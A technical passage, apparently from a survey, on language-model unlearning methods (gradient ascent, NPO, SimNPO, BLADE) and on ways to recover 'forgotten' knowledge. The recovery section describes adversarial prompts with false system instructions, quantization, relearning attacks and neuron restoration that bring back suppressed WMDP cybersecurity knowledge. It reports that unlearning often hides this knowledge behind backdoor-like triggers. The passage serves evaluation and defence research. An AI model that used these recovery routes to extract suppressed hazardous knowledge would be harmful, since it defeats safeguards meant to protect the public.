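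An update is "broad" when it moves weights that other knowledge also depends on. Gradient ascent does this because it follows $g_F$ and its loss has no term for other data. In a language model, nearly all the weights help to process nearly every text, so some overlap is inevitable. Whether the overlap does harm depends on the sum of the products, since positive and negative ones can cancel.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured these inner products while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU, which took about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the damage to other data followed the same course over time as the removal and was about as large. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40. It was much greater in the first third of the model's layers than in the middle and last thirds. They suggest this is because early layers hold general knowledge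 that all text relies on.

So is the damage unavoidable? Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, give an exact condition for a single small step. Suppose a step of fixed length must achieve at least a share $s$ of the most forgetting that a step of that length could produce. Their result, rewritten in terms of the angle between the two gradients, is that the average loss on the retained data must rise only if

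$$\cos(g_F, g_D) > \sqrt{1 - s^2}$$

Plain gradient ascent follows the steepest direction, so $s = 1$ and it does damage whenever the inner product is positive. At $s = 0.6$, some direction avoids damage unless the cosine is above 0.8, which would require the retained data to be very similar to the forget set. Slower forgetting therefore makes it much easier to protect other knowledge. However, the condition covers only one step at a time, and individual facts can get worse even when the average holds steady. Finding the harmless direction also requires $g_D$, and therefore data on what to keep.

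### Ordinary words in the forget set

Much of the overlap comes from structural tokens in the forget examples, such as "writes in the genre of" in the answer about Carmen Montenegro. Yüce and colleagues point out that applying the forget loss to these tokens can damage general language ability. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses a mathematical model that assumes, without measuring it, that a few tokens carry the useful part of the gradient and the rest mainly interfere with retention.

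To spare ordinary words, a method first has to find them. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when several next tokens are plausible. A word like "the" is usually easy to predict, while a name or a date has more plausible alternatives, so the method applies more of the forget loss where entropy is high.

Gradient ascent is somewhat selective from the start. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that a single step raised the loss on proper nouns significantly more than on common nouns, in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But proper nouns tend to name the person, while common nouns often state the fact, such as "mechanic" and "florist" in the example above. The words that most need to be unlearned may therefore be among the last that the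 model unlearns.

### Adding a retain loss

Gradient difference, the first of the standard repairs, adds $\lambda$ times the ordinary loss $\ell_R$ on a retain set $R$. One step now changes the loss on other data $D$ by about

$$\eta\,(g_D \cdot g_F - \lambda\, g_D \cdot g_R)$$

The second term provides the protection, but it has two weaknesses. First, a trained model already fits its retain set well, so $g_R$ starts close to zero, and the correction becomes strong only after the forget term has done some damage. Second, data outside the retain set are protected only if their gradient points in a similar direction to $g_R$. If $g_D \cdot g_R$ is zero, the retain loss does not protect $D$, however large $\lambda$ is.

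*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) shows the second weakness in small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The experiment used gradient ascent with a retain loss to remove facts about where certain people worked. In a model with 20 million weights, accuracy on the retain set never fell below 99%, but accuracy on questions about a separate group of people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, fell by 25%. The model's ability to complete those people's biographies fell by only 10%, so part of the loss was in answering questions rather than in knowledge of the facts.

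The retain loss also doesn't give the total loss a lower bound. Since $-\ell_F$ can fall indefinitely and $\lambda\,\ell_R$ can't go below zero, training can keep lowering the total by making the forget answers less likely, even while the retained answers get worse. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent collapsed on TOFU with or without a retain loss.

### Negative preference optimisation

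Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. It starts from the preference loss that ranks a refusal above the true answer and drops the refusal, keeping only the instruction to make the answer less likely than it was:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the current probability of the whole answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a constant. This "reference model" is the model before unlearning, not the retrained reference. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

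$$w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start $p$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so $w$ is exactly 1 and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. Suppose the probability of the answer "She writes historical fiction." falls from 0.77 to 0.0077, a hundredth of its original value. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is $2 \times 0.01 / 1.01$, or about 0.02, so the push has lost about 98% of its strength. The weight falls less when $\beta$ is smaller. It is 0.18 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

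For the same logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that under NPO the distance from the original weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. On the 10% split of TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tested that reached a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping much of the model's utility.

They also varied the weight of the retain loss. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved utility, as expected, but it also improved forget quality. At a weight of 5, forget quality had dropped again. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, similar to those of the retrained reference.

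Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO can do much of its damage in the early steps, before the push fades, because the weight starts near 1. The weight also depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $p_{\text{ref}}$. If one answer starts with probability 0.9 and another with 0.09, the push fades equally for both after a hundredfold drop, although the first is still ten times as likely as the second. NPO therefore tends to push down strongly memorised answers too little and the rest too much.

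All these forget losses also target one wording. After NPO, a model that Li and colleagues tested no longer gave the stored sentence about the language in which a fictional author writes, but it correctly answered "She mainly writes in English". The forget loss missed other ways of stating the fact, even though it was so broad that it covered ordinary words.

### SimNPO

SimNPO removes the original model from the formula and adjusts for the answer's length $|a|$ in tokens:

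$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|a|}\log p_\theta(a\mid q) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is usually zero. The push now depends on $p^{1/|a|}$, the typical probability of a token in the answer, rather than on how far the answer's probability has fallen. With $\beta = 1$, and before division by the length, the weight is 0.97 when the typical token probability is 0.95 and 0.10 when it is 0.05. Fan and colleagues found that NPO removed short answers less well, so the weight is divided by the length to give them relatively more of the push.

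On the 5% split of TOFU, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO 0.79. Model utility, which is an average over nine numbers, fell only slightly, from 0.62 before unlearning to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO. But ROUGE on questions about the other invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO, while scores on real authors and world facts barely changed. The damage was concentrated on the knowledge most similar to the target, and little of it showed in the average.

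*Unlearning That Lasts* reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original model and lose much of their utility, even with a retain loss, because nothing in the forget loss limits the drift.

### Which of these methods need a retain set?

The forget losses of gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO use only the forget set, while gradient difference also needs a retain set by definition. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) presents SimNPO as working without an explicit retain objective. But Fan and colleagues define the full method as the SimNPO loss plus a retain loss, so it still needs retain data even though it drops NPO's reference model. They also pair NPO with a retain loss.

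In practice, all forget losses seem to need a retain term. Wang and colleagues found that the inner products between forget-loss gradients and gradients on other data remained harmful for every loss they examined, including their own improved versions. Even small effects add up over many steps, so they recommend a retain term in every case. Which knowledge survives then depends on the data in the retain set. Some newer methods, such as *SHRED* (2026), are designed to work without a retain set.

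### The size of the damage on TOFU

Tan and colleagues compared the four methods with Geometric Unlearning on the 10% split of TOFU. Lower extraction strength and ROUGE scores mean more forgetting, and the ideal PrivLeak is zero.

| Model | Method | Extraction strength | ROUGE on target | PrivLeak | Model utility | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient ascent | 0.032 | 0.000 | −21.4 | 0.000 | −0.598 |
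| Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient difference | 0.077 | 0.347 | −36.5 | 0.436 | −0.162 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NPO | 0.099 | 0.248 | −44.0 | 0.418 | −0.180 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SimNPO | 0.054 | 0.398 | −35.3 | 0.423 | −0.175 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.027 | 0.023 | −25.8 | 0.000 | −0.623 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gradient difference | 0.027 | 0.005 | 63.0 | 0.617 | −0.006 |
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | 0.141 | 0.500 | −90.6 | 0.540 | −0.083 |
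| Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.110 | 0.432 | −11.1 | 0.553 | −0.070 |

Gradient ascent fits their general claim, since it destroyed all utility on both models. The results on the 1B model also support the claim, because the three repaired methods each lost between 27% and 30% of the original utility. Gradient difference on the 7B model is an exception. It matched gradient ascent's extraction strength and lost only 1% of the model's utility, even though it is the crudest of the three repairs and its loss has no lower bound. NPO and SimNPO forgot less than gradient difference on that model and lost more utility.

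This row is a counterexample to the idea that broad gradient updates can't unlearn strongly without damaging other knowledge, but it is weaker than it looks. The PrivLeak of 63 and the ROUGE of 0.005 both indicate that the method went well past the retrained reference. Three of the nine numbers in model utility also come from questions about the other invented authors, the same kind of data as the retain set, so the row provides little evidence about knowledge that the retain set didn't cover.

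Gradient ascent with a retain term hardly affected the model in the experiments above, but it did severe damage in others on the same split with a chat version of Llama-2-7B. In *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the share of retained answers that the model got right fell from 94% to 22% after gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss, and to 54% after NPO with the same loss. Wang and colleagues, using Llama-2-7B, measured a utility of zero after gradient ascent with a retain term that holds predictions close to the original model's.

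Model size can't explain that spread, and it may not explain the difference between Tan and colleagues' two models, which come from different generations of Llama. Settings are a more likely cause. Tan and colleagues ran all the older methods at the default settings of a shared software framework, with the same learning rate for both models. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to $\beta$ and $\gamma$ caused large swings in their results. Finding good values took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to another model or data set took six more. The training loss fell steadily while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse, so the loss was not a useful guide.

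Better weighting can also remove much of the damage. Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's term in gradient ascent by a power of the token's probability, so the term has less effect as the token becomes unlikely. With the retain term added, extraction strength on the 10% split fell from 0.83 to 0.03, and utility fell only from 0.635 to 0.624. Extraction strength on the retained authors, which should have stayed the same, fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Forget quality was still far below 0.05, so this model, too, differed from the retrained reference.

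Unrestrained gradient ascent destroys a model, and the common repairs usually lose some neighbour knowledge. The amount lost depends so much on the weighting, the settings and the retain set that one comparison at default settings can't establish a fixed loss for each method, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Tan and colleagues make. The best results also relied on the exact question-answer pairs that had taught the model its facts. When Tan and colleagues used gradient difference with only synthetic prompts on the 1B model, the model lost just 0.037 of utility, but extraction strength was still 0.513.

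### Why frequent facts are harder to remove

TOFU may also make unlearning look easier than it is, since each invented fact appears only a few times in fine-tuning, while a fact about a real public figure may appear in thousands of documents. Krishnan and colleagues tested how much this difference in repetition matters in their experiment with invented biographies. They included ten times as many biographies for one group of people as for another, repeating the same facts in different words. They then unlearned question-answer pairs about one group or the other.

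Accuracy on the target questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when given the start of a biography, the 20-million-weight model still completed about 20 percentage points more of the facts for the frequent group than for the other. The pattern held for gradient ascent and SimNPO, and in models of up to 210 million weights. Larger models kept more of the biographies for the same loss of question-answering accuracy, so the gap between apparent and actual forgetting widened with size. After refusal tuning, the biography completion score stayed at 98% or higher for both groups.

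Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining data are public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and compared sets of facts whose typical counts differed at least 100-fold. For the same loss of utility, the common facts were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped answering questions about them, its score on a true-or-false version of the questions stayed above 99% of its original score.

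Their explanation is that repetition strengthens the model's "belief" in a fact. The inner-product rule suggests another reason. A fact that appears in many training contexts probably affects the model's predictions through many routes, and a forget set with one or two wordings covers only some of them. Removing the rest takes more steps or more examples, and every extra step can raise the loss on other data. Common facts are also likely to share more contexts with knowledge worth keeping, as the capital of France does with other facts about Paris. The experiments don't test this directly, and the common and rare facts in OLMo differ in more than frequency. The invented biographies avoid that confound because the researchers assigned people to the groups and varied only the number of repetitions.

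## How much of the "forgotten" knowledge can be recovered?

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the fact, or it may only have stopped stating it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the first case exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if and only if

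$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If it had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. After true removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the training text had contained. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because a model can often work out a guessable fact from its other knowledge.

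Nobody can compute how much of the "forgotten" information remains in a model with billions of weights, so researchers try to extract it. One success proves that information remained, provided that the model didn't guess the answer or learn it during the attempt. A failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a different attempt might succeed.

### A series of tests

| Test | What the tester needs | What passing shows | What passing leaves open |
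|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | A chat window | Ordinary users won't come across the fact | The model may be refusing, or may respond to another wording |
| Reworded questions and adversarial prompts | A chat window, many attempts | The prompts tried so far don't work | Other prompts might |
| Partial answers | Control over the start of the reply | The method changed more than the first few words | The fact may survive in another wording |
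| Membership tests | Token probabilities | An outsider can't tell that a text was in the training data | The model may know the fact from other texts |
| Lower numerical precision | The weights | The removal survives rounding | Further training may still undo it |
| Training on other forgotten facts | The weights, computing power and some of the forgotten facts | Undoing the suppression of some facts doesn't bring back the rest | A stronger attack might |
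| Training on the forget set itself | The weights, computing power and the forget set | The knowledge is slow to return | Whether the model remembered the facts or learned them again |

The tests further down the table need more access, but they aren't always harder to pass. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, require the weights. Deeb and Roger note that these probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, yet well-chosen prompts, which require only a chat window, still get answers from the same models.

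The tests that matter depend on who might want the knowledge. A company that runs a model on its own servers mainly has to worry about prompts. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can round them or train them further. Membership tests check whether particular text was in the training data, so they are of little use to someone who wants to prevent a model from helping with a weapon.

### Adversarial prompts

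In *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Microsoft Research, 2026), Gupta and colleagues tested the same models with both ordinary measures of forgetting and adversarial prompts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the TOFU authors and then applied NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. They also tried two methods that change only the prompt, but didn't attack these because their forget quality had dropped almost to zero on the larger splits. They describe the results as a gap between seeming to forget information and resisting its recovery.

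The attacks used the 1% split, which has 40 questions about two authors. A second language model wrote adversarial versions of each question in eight styles, including role-play, false claims of authority and openings for the model to complete. If an attempt failed, the attacking model revised the prompt and tried again. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored replies from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer they revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a success.

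| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Simple request for a full answer | False system instructions | Completion | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 70.0% |

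Before unlearning, the average success rate was 87.5%. By this measure, unlearning made the facts only slightly harder to obtain, even though all four models had a forget quality far above the usual threshold of 0.05. That threshold is easy to reach with only 40 questions.

Some of the recovered answers could hardly be guesses, so the models that gave them clearly still held some of the target knowledge. One NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced the author's style. An AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as another author's award.

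The overall rate is much less certain, because Gupta and colleagues report no attack score for a model that never saw the two authors. Such a model would probably score above zero. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports an average ROUGE of 0.41 on the plain questions for a retrained reference model of the same size on the same split. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE, so a model that invents an answer in the right style could often score above 0.2.

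The missing reference score could change the conclusion. If the reference scored zero, NPO would have kept 72.8/87.5, or 83%, of the recoverable knowledge. If it scored 50%, the share would be (72.8 − 50)/(87.5 − 50), or 61%, and if it scored 70%, the share would be 16%. The paper's main example of recovery has the same weakness. A SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model never trained on text about this author could guess that from the name.

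Gupta and colleagues also had one person check ten replies without seeing the judge's scores. The person agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the three errors were wrong answers that the judge counted as leaks. In one of them, a SimNPO model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the reply scored 0.739. The third error was a correct disclosure that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies can't establish an error rate, but they cast particular doubt on the result for RMU, which had the highest attack success. Two of the three RMU replies described a novelist as a writer of programming books, and the third was a general answer guessable from the question.

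Another reason for caution is that, in the table, a simple request for a full factual answer succeeded about as often as most of the more elaborate tricks, so the high rates don't depend on clever prompting. Either these models produced the facts readily, or the judge counted many harmless replies as leaks. The repeated attempts would increase both real leaks and harmless replies counted as leaks.

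Questions in other languages produced far fewer leaks. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) had a ROUGE score above 0.3. The rate was 10% in German for all four methods and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The measure may partly explain this pattern, since a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with an English reference answer, while a German reply would at least share names. The results cover only the unlearned models, so they don't show how much the original model would have revealed in these languages.

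### Lower numerical precision

Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43. Rounding turns both numbers into 0.4, so the change disappears. If unlearning moves every weight by 0.02, about four in five will round to the same value as before, and the rest will change by a full 0.1.

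*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported that rounding a model's weights to four bits brought back much of the knowledge that several unlearning methods seemed to have removed. Methods designed to preserve other knowledge are especially vulnerable, because their low learning rate and retain loss keep the changes to the weights small, and rounding can erase small changes. Rounding to eight bits, which allows 256 values, is much finer and should erase fewer of them.

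Rounding a model's weights to lower precision can recover "forgotten" knowledge with no data about the target and almost no computing power. This can even happen by accident, if an operator tests the full-precision model and then deploys a compressed one. Recovery by rounding is also clearer evidence than recovery by further training that the knowledge was still in the model, because rounding can't teach it new facts.

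### Training on other forgotten facts

If someone trains an unlearned model on the question about Montenegro's genre and its answer, and the model then answers "Historical Fiction", this doesn't show that the model had kept the fact. A model with no earlier training on Montenegro would also learn the answer from this training.

Researchers sometimes measure how quickly a model relearns the forgotten knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that there is usually no baseline for judging what speed is too fast. A model retrained without the data would provide one, but such a model rarely exists for knowledge learned in pretraining. Some methods also make a model harder to fine-tune in general, which slows relearning whether or not the facts are gone.

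Their solution is to train on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. They choose facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing all but one doesn't help anyone guess the last. They split these at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$, and apply the unlearning method to both. An attacker then trains the model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. If the method only suppressed the facts, training that restores $T$ may restore $V$ too. Since nothing in $T$ reveals the answers in $V$, correct answers beyond chance must come from information still in the weights.

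For example, one data set consists of major events of the twentieth century and the years they happened. Learning the years of some events doesn't tell a model the years of the others. A second data set uses subjects from the MMLU exam that share little information, and a third is a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The attacker trained the model on four of five 157-fact parts, 628 facts in all, and tested it on the fifth.

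Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but ran the attack and the test as multiple-choice questions, because real removal shouldn't depend on the format. They limited the main comparison to models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retained material, because otherwise a method could pass by ruining the model.

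They calculate recovery as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

Both models receive the same extra training, so practice with the question format can't explain a high recovery rate. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. Guessing also produces correct answers, so this rate overstates how many facts survived. Suppose the original model gets 80% right on questions with four options. A model with no knowledge would get 25% right, for a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge was still there.

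Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on the birth years of invented people and then applied unlearning methods to those facts. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35%, which may be little better than guessing. This result is consistent with Krishnan and colleagues' results on frequently repeated facts, and it adds to the doubt about how far success on TOFU or MUSE carries over to knowledge from pretraining.

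A positive result in this test is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. A negative result is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because more training or a different attack might still recover it. The test is also hard to apply to a single person, because facts about one life overlap. For example, a question about Montenegro's books could reveal the genre. The test works best when the target is a large collection of separate facts, some of which the attacker already has.

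### Where the knowledge remains

More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for hidden knowledge inside public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures.

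In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. Some of the unlearned models scored near 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This required no further training, so the models can't have learned the answers during the test.

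The study found two main ways the methods hid knowledge. In the first, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered test worked this way. In the second, the answer seems to form partway through the model's layers but is suppressed just before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR do this by making a group of neurons that respond to all text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or hundreds of times as strongly with TAR. Because every text relies on these neurons, changing them could also explain some of the damage these methods do to unrelated knowledge.

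In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning moved some suppressed answers back to first place. Two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's internal signals in one overall direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the share of questions with the correct answer in first place rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

These repairs use information from the original model, but one direction can't contain the separate answers to hundreds of questions, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the unlearned model's weights. The repairs are better evidence of hidden knowledge than of a practical danger, because an attacker who had the original model wouldn't need to repair the unlearned one.

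### Flatter loss surfaces

Rounding and brief fine-tuning both move the weights a short distance. One response is to look for weights at which the model still fails to produce the target after any small move. Fan and colleagues, who introduced SimNPO, took this approach in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025). In its basic form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

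where $\delta$ is a change to the weights no larger than $\rho$. Ordinary unlearning lowers the forget loss at one point. This version lowers its worst value anywhere nearby, so the loss surface around the final weights is flatter. At each step, training first finds the small change that would best restore the target and then updates the model to resist it.

Fan and colleagues found that this made NPO more resistant to relearning. The modified method uses the same forget and retain sets as the original but calculates the gradient of the forget loss twice at every step, which roughly doubles the computation for that loss. The objective protects only within the distance $\rho$, so an attacker can still train for longer and move the weights further. Increasing $\rho$ gives more protection but makes it harder to keep the retain loss low.

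### Distillation into a fresh model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough solution. The method first unlearns the target in the usual way, then trains a new model from random weights to match the unlearned model's predictions. The new model can learn the target knowledge only from those predictions or from the training text, so facts still hidden in the first model don't carry over unless they appear in one of the two.

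Lee and colleagues found that the new models were much harder to retrain on the removed knowledge than models that had only been unlearned. This gain is larger than a flatter loss surface can guarantee, because the old weights are gone. But the process requires enough text and computing power to train a capable model again, much of which unlearning was supposed to save. Lee and colleagues also tested a less demanding version that adds random noise to the unlearned weights and then repairs the model by distillation. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair then takes more computation.

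The first stage still matters because distillation copies probabilities, and most of the models that Shone and Dunlap tested still gave the correct answer the highest probability of the four answers. A refusal-tuned model may also continue "She" with "writes historical fiction". If the text used in distillation contains such openings, the new model could learn the fact from them. Developers would therefore need to keep the target out of this text too, much as they would when filtering pretraining data.

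### BLADE

BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues introduced in August 2026, makes the model uncertain about every token in the target answers. Its forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V - H_t\big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $H_t$ the entropy of the model's prediction at position $t$. Entropy is highest, at $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. With $\tau = 0.7$ and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the push stops once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among about 3,800 tokens, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

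Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three ordinary training steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage. The forgetting step also penalizes retain loss above a set budget. The penalty's weight rises quickly when the loss is over budget and falls only a tenth as fast when it is under. BLADE trains only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the frozen original weights. When it updated all the weights instead, its score for retained knowledge on the Harry Potter books fell from 0.658 to 0.306.

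On the 1% split of TOFU with a Llama model of one billion weights, BLADE resisted prompts better than the alternatives:

| Method | Success of adversarial prompts | Success of optimised suffixes | PrivLeak | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 2.5% | 0% | 88.4 | 0.599 |
| PDU | 8.7% | 4% | −39.3 | 0.602 |
| NPO | 22.5% | 20% | −88.3 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 26.3% | 16% | −86.8 | 0.557 |
| SimNPO | 50.0% | 28% | −99.3 | 0.594 |

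PDU is another method that constrains the retain loss. The adversarial prompts came from two fixed templates, and an attack counted as successful if the reply had a ROUGE score above 0.5. The suffixes were 20-token strings that a search program optimised to produce the correct answer, and they were tested on 25 questions. For NPO and RMU, the prompts' success rates are less than a third of those Gupta and colleagues found. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the model here was smaller, the prompts were fixed and the threshold was stricter. But they show how much an attack success rate depends on how researchers define it.

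Toufikuzzaman and colleagues interpret a positive PrivLeak value as the absence of leakage, but in the MUSE convention a value as high as 88.4 is itself a sign of tampering. BLADE's replies to questions about the target sometimes consist of meaningless tokens, and their average ROUGE is 0.04, far below the retrained reference's 0.41. The researchers argue that such output is better than a plausible falsehood and suggest replacing it with "I don't know".

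Removal was also weaker on longer, real texts. On the BBC news articles, BLADE still scored 0.545 on questions about the target, while the retrained reference scored 0.324. But BLADE's overall balance of forgetting and retention on this set stayed nearly constant through four successive removals, whereas PDU's collapsed after two.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that training the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass undid much of the gain. BLADE's overall TOFU score, which combines forgetting with utility, fell by an average of 69% across two model sizes and three splits, from about 0.82 to about 0.26. PDU's fell by an average of 61%. Before any relearning, SimNPO's score on the smaller model was roughly the same as BLADE's after relearning, at settings that left the average probability of the target answers at about 0.85. Because the attack used the forget set, some of the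 recovery could be new learning. Running the same attack on a model retrained without the forget set would show how much.

BLADE requires both a forget set and a retain set. For the 10% split, these were 400 question-answer pairs about the target and 3,600 about other authors. On the one-billion-parameter model, BLADE took 12.8 minutes and used 12 gigabytes of memory, while NPO took 5.9 minutes and used 29 gigabytes.

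The adapters introduce a vulnerability that none of these attacks measure. An operator can switch the adapters off to get the original model back, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage. But anyone who receives the adapters as separate files can do the same and recover all the target knowledge without any training. A developer who publishes the weights would at least have to merge the adapters into them first.

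## What does it mean to unlearn without the original training data?

Several newer methods need less data than BLADE. Their developers call them "data-free", "source-free", "corpus-free" or "blind", but these labels have no fixed meanings. A method with one of these labels may lack the original examples of what to keep or of what to remove, and nearly all of the methods use something else in place of the missing examples.

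### What each method takes in

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) starts with the exact examples to be removed but without the rest of the training data, so it uses a surrogate data set with similar statistics. SHRED uses a forget set but no retain set.

*Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "data-free" to mean that the developer doesn't have the forget set. Its method, DFSU, is for a developer who knows what kind of private detail to remove, such as IP addresses, but has no access to the records. DFSU generates imitation records and unlearns those.

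Other methods start from an anchor, such as a person's name. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls MAGE "corpus-free", and the method needs only a name such as "Taylor Swift" or a one-sentence description. It asks the model questions about that person and turns the answers into training examples. Geometric Unlearning inserts the name into generated prompts.

In the reverse case, the developer keeps the retain set and deletes the forget set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper et al., 2026) calls this "partially-blind" unlearning and proposes a method, RELOAD. *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) presents GFOES, which works without the forget set and with only 5% of the original data, but its tests cover image classifiers, not language models.

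| Method | Label | What specifies the target | What protects other knowledge | Less obvious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, BLADE | None | Forget set | Retain set | – |
| SHRED | No retain set | Forget set | No separate examples | – |
| Basaran and colleagues' method | Source-free | Forget set | Surrogate data set | Size of the original data set, properties of the loss, distance between surrogate and original data |
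| DFSU | Data-free | Generated private records | The ordinary words in those records | Sentence templates from the private data, a second model that reconstructs text, text to train it on, a language model that marks private details |
| MAGE | Corpus-free | A name or short description | Generated questions about neighbours, optionally a general retain set | A tool that picks out names and events in the model's answers |
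| Geometric Unlearning | Original-corpus-free | A name in generated prompts | Generated prompts about other names, a frozen copy of the original model | Prompts that produce refusals, settings compared by means of the true answers |
| RELOAD | Partially blind | The difference between two gradients | Retain set | A gradient saved at the end of training |
| GFOES | Zero-glance | Generated examples of a class | 5% of the original data | – |

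Newatia and colleagues write that "we cannot unlearn from nothing," and every method in the table does need some input besides the model's weights, because the weights alone don't indicate what to remove.

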